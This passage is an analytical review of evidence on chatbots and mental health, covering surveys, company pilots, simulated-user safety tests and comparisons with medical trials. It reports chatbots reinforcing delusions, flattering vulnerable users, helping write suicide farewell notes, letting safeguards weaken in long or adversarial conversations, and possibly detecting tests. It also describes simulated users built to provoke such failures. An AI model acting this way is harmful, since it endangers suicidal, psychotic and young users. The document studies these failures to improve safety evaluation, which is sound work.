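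The survey revealed a problem with asking people why they use chatbots. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason, yet about half described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner. In the complete chat histories that 244 people donated, more than 80% of the sessions centered on emotional or social support. People who donate their chats may differ from other users, but a study that grouped users by their stated reasons would probably misclassify many of them.

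Surveying the same people over time helps researchers check for reverse causation. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month survey by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who questioned adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

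The second finding is less likely to be explained by reverse causation, because the chatbot use came first, but confounding could still explain it. Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, house moves and other major events, but a gradual decline in mood or a weakening friendship could lead first to more chatbot use and then to greater isolation. The result also depended on the measure, since chatbot use did not predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

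These results do not necessarily conflict with those of the trials. Mindsurf, which reduced loneliness, is a therapy app, and most of the women used it lightly. The Replika trial, which found no significant effect, was shorter than the interval between two of Folk and Dunn's surveys. A slow effect, or one limited to people who seek out a chatbot for company, would fit all three studies. The studies would also be consistent if the chatbots had no effect on the people surveyed and other changes in their lives produced the survey's pattern.

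*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most deliberate attempt to imitate a trial. In a target trial emulation, researchers first describe the trial they would like to run, including who would be eligible, what each group would do and when follow-up would take place. They then look in existing data for people who happen to have followed each plan, and adjust statistically to make the groups comparable. This adjustment replaces random assignment, but it can balance only measured characteristics.

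Perlis and colleagues used surveys of American adults from June 2024 to January 2025 to compare people who used generative AI at least several times a week, for work, school or personal reasons, with people who used it less. At follow-up, frequent users had improved by 0.18 points more on the PHQ-9 depression scale, with a confidence interval from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse. If the study adequately adjusted for other differences between the groups, frequent use does not cause a substantial average increase in depression.

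That interval could still be consistent with harm to a minority of users. If a tenth of frequent users got 5 points worse and the rest were unaffected, the average would shift by 0.5 points. Perlis and colleagues found no significant differences in effect between kinds of people, but only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants returned for follow-up. If frequent users made up 15% of them, as they had at the start, the analysis included about 470 frequent users. About one of them would have a vulnerability that affects one person in 500. Perlis and colleagues say they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people.

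The low rate of return adds another doubt, since the worst affected may not have come back. Unlike a real trial, which follows people from their first use, the emulation grouped them by how often they were using AI when the survey reached them. Anyone who had got worse early on and given up would have counted as an infrequent user. Someone who used AI for spreadsheets every day was also in the same group as someone who confided in it every night. The study is good evidence against the idea that AI use in general makes people depressed, but most critics of chatbots make a much narrower claim.

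### Purpose-built chatbots outside randomised trials

Developers of therapy chatbots have begun to publish data on their products in use. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a "real-world pilot" of Ash, a mental health chatbot available in app stores. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79 over ten weeks. But the study had no control group and included only people who scored at least 10 on a depression or anxiety questionnaire. People who join a study when they feel bad tend to feel better later, as people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial did.

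The participants were also less typical of a public product than "real-world" suggests. Hull and colleagues began with 1,808 user records:

| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| All records reviewed | | 1,808 |
| Possibly fraudulent | 563 | 1,245 |
| Declined to take part | 344 | 901 |
| Technical problems | 56 | 845 |
| Did not meet the clinical criteria | 540 | 305 |

The criteria excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts, much as a trial would. They also required at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results could not include anyone who tried Ash, felt worse and deleted it within days.

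Of the 218 participants who answered the depression questionnaire at six weeks, five (2.3%) had got worse. Hull and colleagues compare this favourably with a rate of 12% among people on waiting lists in other research. The other 87 participants didn't answer at six weeks. Ash's rate would reach 12% only if 32 of them had got worse, so dropout after the first follow-up is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Losses before the first follow-up, or differences between Ash's participants and the people on waiting lists, could still account for it.

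Software flagged 76 of the 7,493 sessions for possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had pointed all of these users to appropriate help. The researchers also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for missed crises and found none. By the rule of three, up to 0.25% of the unflagged sessions (about 18) could still have contained one. This is reassuring for people who had no active suicidal thoughts at the start.

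In the groups of Ash participants that improved, those who used it more improved more. ChatGPT's heaviest users, by contrast, showed more signs of dependence. Reverse causation could produce both correlations even if neither product had any effect. People may keep using a therapy app because they are getting better and stop when they are not, and they may turn to ChatGPT more as their lives get worse.

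Ash relies on software to detect a crisis and suggest where to find help. Sona, another mental health chatbot, also has clinicians who contact the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested this arrangement in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. They recruited two groups of adults through websites for research participants, so these were not ordinary customers either. In both groups, Sona alerted the clinicians if someone reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. In the second group, a language model also read each finished conversation and raised an alert if it found signs of suicide risk.

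In a separate set of conversations that experts had already labelled, the model flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of the other 309. Clinicians first tried to contact a participant about 11 minutes after an alert, on average.

Reaching people was much harder. In the second group, 172 of 650 participants triggered at least one alert within 30 days, and clinicians reached 73 of them (42%), compared with 31% in the first group, before the clinicians began using text messages. Of the 99 people in the second group whom nobody reached, 55 kept talking to Sona, but Glasner and colleagues point out that continued use does not establish that they were safe.

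One participant triggered an alert at the beginning of the study and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later, the participant triggered another alert, replied to a text and described concrete plans for suicide. The clinician had the local crisis service arrange a visit, and police found the person, who denied any intention of suicide. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the contacts prevented any harm. Most people at possible risk did not have a conversation with a human, even though the chatbot had round-the-clock staff on weekdays, a fast response and an excellent detector.

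The questionnaire set off 234 alerts and conversations only 50, although the participants were using an app meant for talking about their well-being. The questionnaire also asks about milder thoughts, such as being better off dead, and 30 of the 71 follow-up assessments found no suicide risk. Still, many people who will tick a box about such thoughts apparently don't mention them to a chatbot, so counts based only on what users write, like OpenAI's, will miss these people.

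Sona's arrangement would be difficult to extend to a general-purpose chatbot. Spending half an hour on each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week would take 15,000 full-time clinicians. When they enrolled, Sona's participants had agreed to be contacted by clinicians and had named someone to call in an emergency, but most of those who triggered an alert still did not respond.

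## Tests with scripted and simulated users

To study how a chatbot answers a suicidal or psychotic person without putting anyone at risk, researchers can write the user's messages in advance or have another language model play the user. The invented user can be a child or someone whom the trials excluded. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* that simulation allows tests that would be unethical or impractical with real people.

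### Fixed scripts

The simplest test sends every chatbot the same messages. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes one in which researchers sent 29 chatbots increasingly worrying messages based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard tool for assessing suicide risk. According to Scienceline, 24 of the chatbots were for mental health and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers rated none as adequate, 15 as marginal, meaning that the chatbot did too little but probably did not increase the risk, and 14 as inadequate. A chatbot labeled for mental health may therefore still respond poorly in a crisis.

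Clear emergencies may be the easier cases. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots agreed adequately with experts when the risk was very low or very high but could not reliably distinguish the levels in between.

Scripted tests can also include children as users. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of test prompts on child safety, includes a teenager who finds it easier to talk to the AI than to other pupils and asks it to become a permanent character called Nyx. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed. Across the whole set, it failed 31.9% of the prompts, compared with 21.7% for GPT-5.5 and 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates also cover prompts from people who might endanger a child, such as someone who wants software to estimate ages from profile pictures.

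In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models one scripted message a day for a month. The messages came from an invented man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some of them about the AI itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat his messages as a possible clinical problem on day 3, and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did.

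Of the models that recognised the problem, GPT-5.1 Instant offered the man support but never suggested he take a break from talking to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues consider both patterns potentially harmful, the first because the model presents itself as sufficient help and the second because it treats mild experiences as illness too early and then withdraws.

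In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), 43 therapists and trainees assessed OLMo-2-32b, an open model. The model became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk, which the paper describes as contrary to good clinical practice. But continuing to talk, which may be right for a suicidal user, may be wrong for one whose delusions concern the chatbot. A chatbot's safety score therefore depends partly on which of these users the researchers had in mind.

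A fixed script makes comparisons fair because every model gets the same messages, but it can't respond to what a chatbot writes. If a model gave the invented man advice that would have sent a real person to a doctor on day 3, his condition would still worsen as scripted.

### A model that plays the user

VERA-MH, the test of responses to suicide risk, uses a language model to play the user. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) rejected scripts as unrealistic and human actors as expensive, hard to scale and ethically questionable.

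The test begins with 100 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. Clinicians assigned 30 of them a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 no risk. The no-risk personas help show whether a chatbot raises the alarm unnecessarily. The developers assigned other characteristics, including age, isolation, recent troubles and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts, randomly and independently of one another, so the personas can't reproduce how these characteristics cluster in real people.

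A language model then plays each persona in conversation with the chatbot. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told the model to match its language to the persona and to leave if it was getting nothing useful. Many simulated users then left in apparent frustration. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, each with at most 30 turns (a turn is usually one message and its reply).

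Another model, the judge, reads the finished conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover VERA-MH's five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asks about suicide risk. Within each aspect, the judge starts with the most serious failures and stops at the first one it finds. A chatbot gets the best rating only if the judge finds none. This procedure shows developers which failure lowered the chatbot's rating.

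To test the judge, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared its ratings with those of clinicians. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 conversations from an earlier version with ten personas. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the judge scored 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating. The judge did not necessarily outperform the clinicians, because a majority rating reduces the effect of individual errors and is easier to match than one person's opinion.

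These are good results for an automated judge. But all the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and had trained with the same scoring guide. Their agreement shows that people can apply the guide consistently, not that chatbots with better ratings prevent more suicides. The clinicians also gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, and in one conversation the model simulating the user refused to play the role.

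### Users designed to provoke failures

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave their simulated users a more aggressive task in a test called SIM-VAIL. The test was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action or become a source of emotional dependence. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

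The model playing the user had instructions to stay in character and try to provoke a safety failure without directly asking for ways to cause harm. It ended the conversation once it judged the attempt successful, or after ten turns. A separate model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest (worst) for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores were significantly lower for mentally healthy users with the same six aims, which is evidence that the chatbots did worse with vulnerable users than with healthy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced many of them.

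Which models play the user and judge the replies affects the result. The original test used Claude models for both roles. When OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That is still below every other chatbot's score in the original test, but it is a large change for a model that had scored close to the minimum.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 27 clinicians rate individual exchanges. The correlation between ratings was 0.49 for a clinician and the judge, and 0.41 for two clinicians. The judge's ratings therefore matched a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did, but clinicians often disagreed about how concerning a reply was. VERA-MH's narrower questions may explain some of its higher agreement, although the two studies used different statistics.

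Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover everything that might go wrong. The term reasonably describes the kinds of failure they found, but it is misleading about how often failures happen, because a user who is trying to provoke failures will probably find more than an ordinary user.

Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic analysed real chats and sent anonymised patterns from them to Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. In these conversations, newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions.

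Most models still helped too readily with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the requested material. A test that only checks whether a chatbot mentions a crisis line would pass these replies.

### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI writes that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. In *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, Harrison Dupré reports that Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and the non-profit Common Sense Media similarly found that chatbots' performance fell dramatically in longer conversations resembling teenagers' real use.

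Scores in SIM-VAIL also became more concerning as conversations went on. But the simulated users kept trying to provoke a failure, so the chatbots may have been reacting to greater pressure rather than to the length of the conversation.

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, separated these influences. They took 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, and inserted them at different points in transcripts, up to 200 speaker turns in. Then 49 models and eight clinicians had to identify the suicidal ones. The study measured accuracy with the F1 score:

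F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of suicidal statements correctly identified, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of suicidal statements missed. A perfect score is 1.

The clinicians averaged 0.86 at detecting suicidal thoughts, both at the start of a transcript and after 200 turns. Scores fell in every model family as the transcripts went on, but eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians at 200 turns. A model can therefore get worse at detecting suicidal thoughts over a conversation and still be good at it.

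The decline was steepest when the preceding text was adversarial, meaning it was designed to undermine the model's instructions, so length alone did not explain it. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts but only 38% in the adversarial text. This suggests that repetition is a simple, partial remedy for ordinary long conversations. However, the models only had to classify statements, and a chatbot that recognises a suicidal message may still answer it badly.

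*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot replies using conversations from people who reported psychological harm. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of this rise could reflect differences between conversations, since only long ones could supply 350 earlier messages. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of replies that support delusions by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on flattery.

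A longer conversation history can also make a model safer, because it contains more evidence that the user is unwell. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a simulated delusional conversation they gave the models. According to 404 Media, the safer models, including Claude and the newest GPT model, became more cautious as the conversation grew longer.

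OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company did not publish the underlying rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving four in ten unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten.

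The figure is also hard to reconcile with an earlier one. The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was already more than 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations, and a rate above 95% can't rise by 50%. The later test must have been harder, or the model must have started from a much lower level of safety.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Simulated tests are larger than most trials, but they can still miss rare failures. A full run of VERA-MH includes 60 conversations with high-risk personas. Even if all 60 were independent and a chatbot handled every one well, its failure rate in such conversations could be as high as 5% by the rule of three. Among the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal plans in a week, a 5% rate would affect 60,000 people.

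Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information from a test in which nothing has gone wrong. A language model's replies vary, so a message that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another attempt. The chance that a particular message produces the harmful behaviour is its elicitation probability. If n messages have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

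1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each message has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, a test of a thousand messages would almost certainly produce none, but a million messages would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

In practice, a few unusually risky messages often account for much of the danger. Jones and colleagues therefore look at Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one message in n exceeds. They found that for large n it roughly follows

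−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

C and k are constants that researchers estimate from the ten riskiest messages in the test. Each time n grows tenfold, the formula multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same fraction. In an invented example, that fraction is three-quarters:

| One message in | Has an elicitation probability above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
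| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Even if no message in this test produced a harmful reply when tried once, the worst of a million messages is forecast to produce one about once in every 20 attempts.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of messages. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to estimate a number of victims. They tested forecasts about instructions for making dangerous substances and choices such as seeking power, but not about conversations on mental health. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many messages as the test, whereas forecasting from a thousand messages to a billion would require covering a million times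 as many.

The method also assumes that test messages come from the same distribution as messages in public use. VERA-MH does not meet this condition, because 30% of its personas are high-risk, while only 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage, which a company can do more easily than an outside researcher. But past usage becomes a poorer guide as people find new uses for a chatbot.

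### From simulated conversations to real users

VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL reach the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software exchange text with a model directly. The public mostly uses an app or website, where the company may add instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had a language model play users with conspiratorial, manic or psychotic ideas, and ran 14 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and route. To test ChatGPT's public interface, they copied the messages in by hand.

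ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the public interface. It referred users to help 40 times as often in the public interface as through the API. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with more harmful behaviour in the public interface. So no standard correction can convert an API result into a result for the product. Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API endpoint (the address through which software reaches a model) two months apart and found that its behaviour had reversed completely.

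Even this comparison left out memory, because the researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next.

A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised their audit, but a chatbot could recognise a test without mentioning it.

The clinicians in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or apparently genuine. But a set of plausible exchanges can still be unrepresentative. SIM-VAIL has the same number of conversations for mania as for depression, and its simulated users stop after ten turns, whereas a real person in a manic episode might continue all night.

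Simulated users also have no health to lose. They can't go without sleep, stop taking medication or follow a chatbot's advice after the conversation ends. For one kind of conversation, the additional harm from bad replies is approximately

number of such conversations × share with a bad reply × added risk of harm from a bad reply

Company data help estimate how many users are suicidal, and simulations help estimate how often those users get a bad reply, if the simulations resemble real use. Neither shows how often a bad reply causes serious harm. If 60,000 suicidal users got a bad reply in a week, 600 would be seriously harmed at a rate of one in 100, but only six at a rate of one in 10,000.

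## When medical trial results held in routine use and when they did not

Doctors have long had to judge whether the results of drug trials apply to their own patients. Many of the differences between chatbot trials and public use, such as excluded patients, close supervision and heavy prompting, also arise in medicine. Some treatments had smaller benefits or new harms in routine use, while the trial results for others held up well.

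### Trials that explain and trials that help people choose

In the 1967 paper that separated explanatory from pragmatic trials, the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch gave the example of a drug taken for 30 days to make cancer more sensitive to radiotherapy. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* describes how the two kinds of trial would test it. In the explanatory trial, the comparison group also waits 30 days before radiotherapy, perhaps on a placebo, so the groups differ only in the drug. In the pragmatic trial, the comparison group starts radiotherapy immediately, as ordinary patients would.

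The two trials could give opposite answers even if researchers ran both perfectly. Suppose the drug makes radiotherapy more effective, but tumours grow during the 30-day wait. The explanatory trial will favour the drug because both groups wait. The pragmatic trial may favour immediate radiotherapy. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* quotes Schwartz and Lellouch, who wrote that explanatory trials aim at "understanding" and pragmatic trials at "decision".

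Controlled conditions can also hide side effects. *Making trials matter* gives the example of the Heart Outcomes Prevention Evaluation, a trial that doctors might consult when trying to prevent a second stroke. After applying a long list of exclusions, researchers removed nearly one in ten of the remaining patients during a run-in phase before random assignment, for not following the treatment, having side effects or withdrawing consent. Removing people who react badly protects them, but it also makes side effects rarer in the trial than among patients who have not been screened this way.

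*Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials* argues that a treatment that fails under favourable conditions will also fail in practice, but one that succeeds may not succeed in practice. The reverse applies to harms. A chatbot that harms screened and supervised volunteers will probably harm the public too, but a lack of harm among those volunteers is much weaker evidence that it is safe for public use. Both inferences have exceptions. For example, the Rosie trial found no benefit partly because most participants had few symptoms at the start, so a similar chatbot might still help people who are unwell.

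Distrust of trials can also do harm. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, describes doubts about external validity as clinicians' most frequent criticism of trials and one reason doctors underuse treatments that work. He also argues that judging whether a result applies requires clinical expertise more than statistical expertise, including detailed knowledge of the illness and how doctors usually manage it. For chatbots, the equivalent is knowledge of how people use them outside studies, and much of that information is in company records.

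### Scoring the Therabot trial

PRECIS-2 is a tool for describing how closely a trial resembles routine care. *Matching trial design decisions to the needs* (Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues, 2015) presents it as a way for researchers to design trials around the people who will use the results. More than 80 trial specialists and others helped develop it.

Researchers score nine features of a trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). According to *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design*, three features describe the participants and where the trial takes place, three describe how people deliver and follow the treatment, and three describe the data. For eligibility, *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* explains that a trial scores 1 if it has many exclusions or extra selection tests, and 5 if its criteria are essentially the same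 as in usual care.

The Therabot trial is a useful example because its domains differ so much. In the scores below, routine use means a public release of the same app. Dartmouth says participants had unlimited access during the four weeks of treatment.

| Domain | Therabot trial | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with clinical symptoms, minus several high-risk groups | 3 |
| Recruitment | Online advertisements, which a company might also use | 4 |
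| Setting | A phone app that people across the United States used in daily life | 5 |
| Organisation | Staff read every reply and contacted participants when necessary | 1 |
| Flexibility in delivery | Users decided when to talk and what about | 4 |
| Flexibility in adherence | Daily reminders for four weeks, though ordinary apps send these too | 3 |
| Follow-up | Questionnaires after four and eight weeks | 2 |
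| Primary outcome | Symptoms, which matter directly to users | 4 |
| Primary analysis | Groups compared as assigned, whatever their level of use | 4 |

These scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably score several features a point higher or lower. *Facing the Realities of Pragmatic Design Choices in Environmental Health Studies* notes that researchers have no agreed way to summarise the nine scores. They average 3.3 here, slightly towards the pragmatic end, but the trial scores 1 on the feature that matters most for safety. A developer could therefore honestly call the trial fairly realistic while having no evidence about Therabot used without staff.

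PRECIS-2 also leaves out some things that matter for chatbots. None of its nine domains covers the comparison group, so using a waiting list does not lower the Therabot trial's scores. None covers whether the treatment will stay the same after the trial, which is a smaller concern with a pill than with software. And because the tool compares a trial with routine use of the same treatment, it does not score how well a result from Therabot applies to ChatGPT.

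Even high scores would not mean that a result applies everywhere. *Pragmatic trials and implementation science* argues that pragmatic trials have no claim to wide applicability. A trial that fits ordinary care in one health service may fit poorly in another. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* adds that the average effect of a treatment in routine care does not show its effect on a particular patient, such as an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and chronic kidney failure.

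### Patients whom most trials would have excluded

STAR\*D, an American study of depression treatment, enrolled 4,041 outpatients between 2001 and 2004. Its researchers excluded few people and did not recruit through advertisements, so the participants were patients who had sought care on their own. All of them started on the antidepressant citalopram.

In 2009, the researchers reported how many of these patients would have qualified for a typical trial of a new antidepressant. To qualify, a patient had to have fairly severe depression, an episode shorter than two years, no obsessive-compulsive disorder, and no more than one other psychiatric disorder and one other medical condition. Of the 2,855 patients they could classify, 635 (22%) met all the criteria.

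| | Would have qualified | Would not have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 635 | 2,220 |
| Symptoms at least halved | 51.6% | 39.1% |
| Depression in remission | 34.4% | 24.7% |
| Admitted to a psychiatric hospital | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The two groups took similar doses, and the gaps in response and remission remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients. A trial limited to the first group would have made doctors too optimistic about how their patients would fare. It would also have recorded only two psychiatric admissions and missed the 56 in the second group.

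But these differences in outcomes may not reflect differences in the drug's effect. Everyone took citalopram, so the study can't show how either group would have done without it. Suppose 20% of the first group and 10% of the second would have recovered on a placebo. Citalopram would then have added 14.4 percentage points in the first group and 14.7 in the second, nearly the same benefit, and the excluded patients would have done worse only because they were more ill. The same caution applies to claims that chatbots are worse for vulnerable users. People with a history of psychosis will have more crises than other people whatever app they use, so a higher crisis rate among them is not enough to show that a chatbot affects them more.

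The remission figures are also disputed. *Restoring STAR\*D*, a 2025 reanalysis, criticises the original publications for using a remission measure chosen after the fact and for including patients who should not have been in the analysis. Earlier reanalyses by the same group found markedly lower remission rates than the published ones. The remission rates in the table are therefore doubtful. The difference in hospital admissions does not depend on how researchers define remission, but it could depend on which patients they include.

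*Antidepressant Response in Major Depressive Disorder*, which compares trials with observational studies, concludes that doctors should expect larger improvements in trials than in ordinary practice. Part of the difference may come from which patients enter trials and the extra attention they receive there.

### A drug that spread beyond the trial's conditions

The drug spironolactone reduced the risk of death by 30% among patients with severe heart failure in the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES). Its best-known danger is hyperkalaemia, a high level of potassium in the blood that can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. The danger is greater in patients who also take ACE inhibitors, another standard treatment for heart failure. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that 14 patients on spironolactone in RALES had severe hyperkalaemia, compared with 10 on placebo, and that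 the difference was not statistically significant.

Doctors began prescribing the drug much more often as soon as the results appeared in 1999. Juurlink and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. They looked at patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure:

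| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that there were 560 more admissions and 73 more deaths in hospital (confidence interval 27 to 120) during 2001 than expected. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, so they did not detect the benefit that had justified the prescriptions.

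Spironolactone is the most likely cause of the rise in admissions, because it was already known to raise potassium and admissions increased along with prescriptions. But the Ontario study had no comparison group, and something else could have changed around 1999.

The Ontario results do not contradict the RALES results for the trial's own patients. The risk of spironolactone depended heavily on who took it and how closely doctors monitored them. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* describes an American study in which prescriptions rose sevenfold after RALES, and 31% of the patients had kidney or potassium readings that would have excluded them from the trial. In Tayside, Scotland, doctors tested patients' blood more often as they prescribed more spironolactone, and hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia did not rise.

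General-purpose chatbots have fewer safeguards against this kind of spread. A doctor can check a patient's kidneys before prescribing spironolactone, but nobody checks a person's psychiatric history before they open ChatGPT. Juurlink and colleagues could detect the harm because Ontario records who gets which drug. Hospitals have no comparable record of who uses which chatbot.

### Digital therapy outside the trial

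Software can lose its benefit in routine use because people stop opening it. Baumel, Edan and Kane (2019), in *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement*, compared published usage figures for seven apps and three web programs for mental health with a web analytics company's data on ordinary users. In the 11 comparisons where researchers had recruited participants and given them assessments, the median rate of use was 4.06 times as high in the trial as outside it.

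A difference like this could arise if the company's data missed much of people's use. Baumel and colleagues checked this using three papers that had recorded ordinary users without recruiting them. The ratios were 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27, close to the 1 that accurate data would give.

Baumel and colleagues' comparison left out studies that paid people to use a program or had staff remind them to use it, according to a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Even without these, recruitment, contact with researchers and questionnaires apparently produced a large difference between trials and ordinary use, perhaps because they attract keener users as well as encouraging them. Trials that add payments or daily reminders could differ even more. The ratios also varied so widely that dividing a trial's figure by four would be a poor correction for any particular app. Fleming, Bavin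 and colleagues (2018) note in *Beyond the Trial* that developers seldom publish their own figures.

Average use may be misleading for general-purpose chatbots. The typical member of the public may use ChatGPT for emotional support less than a trial participant assigned to use a chatbot every day, while the heaviest users talk to it for hours. Lower typical use would reduce the average benefit without protecting the people most at risk from heavy use.

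*Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports on REEACT, a British trial of computerised CBT offered by family doctors. Researchers randomly assigned 691 adults with depression to usual care alone or usual care plus one of two programs, the commercial Beating the Blues or the free MoodGYM. Technicians phoned participants each week to encourage them. Developer-led trials had already found that both programs worked, and national guidelines recommended this kind of treatment.

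| | Beating the Blues | MoodGYM | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 | 242 | 239 |
| Opened the program | 83% | 77% | |
| Median sessions completed | 2 of 8 | 1 of 6 | |
| Still depressed after four months | 50% | 49% | 44% |

Neither program did significantly better than usual care at four months. MoodGYM had an advantage at 12 months that was no longer evident at 24. The trial could have missed a small benefit, particularly because about a quarter of participants did not answer at four months.

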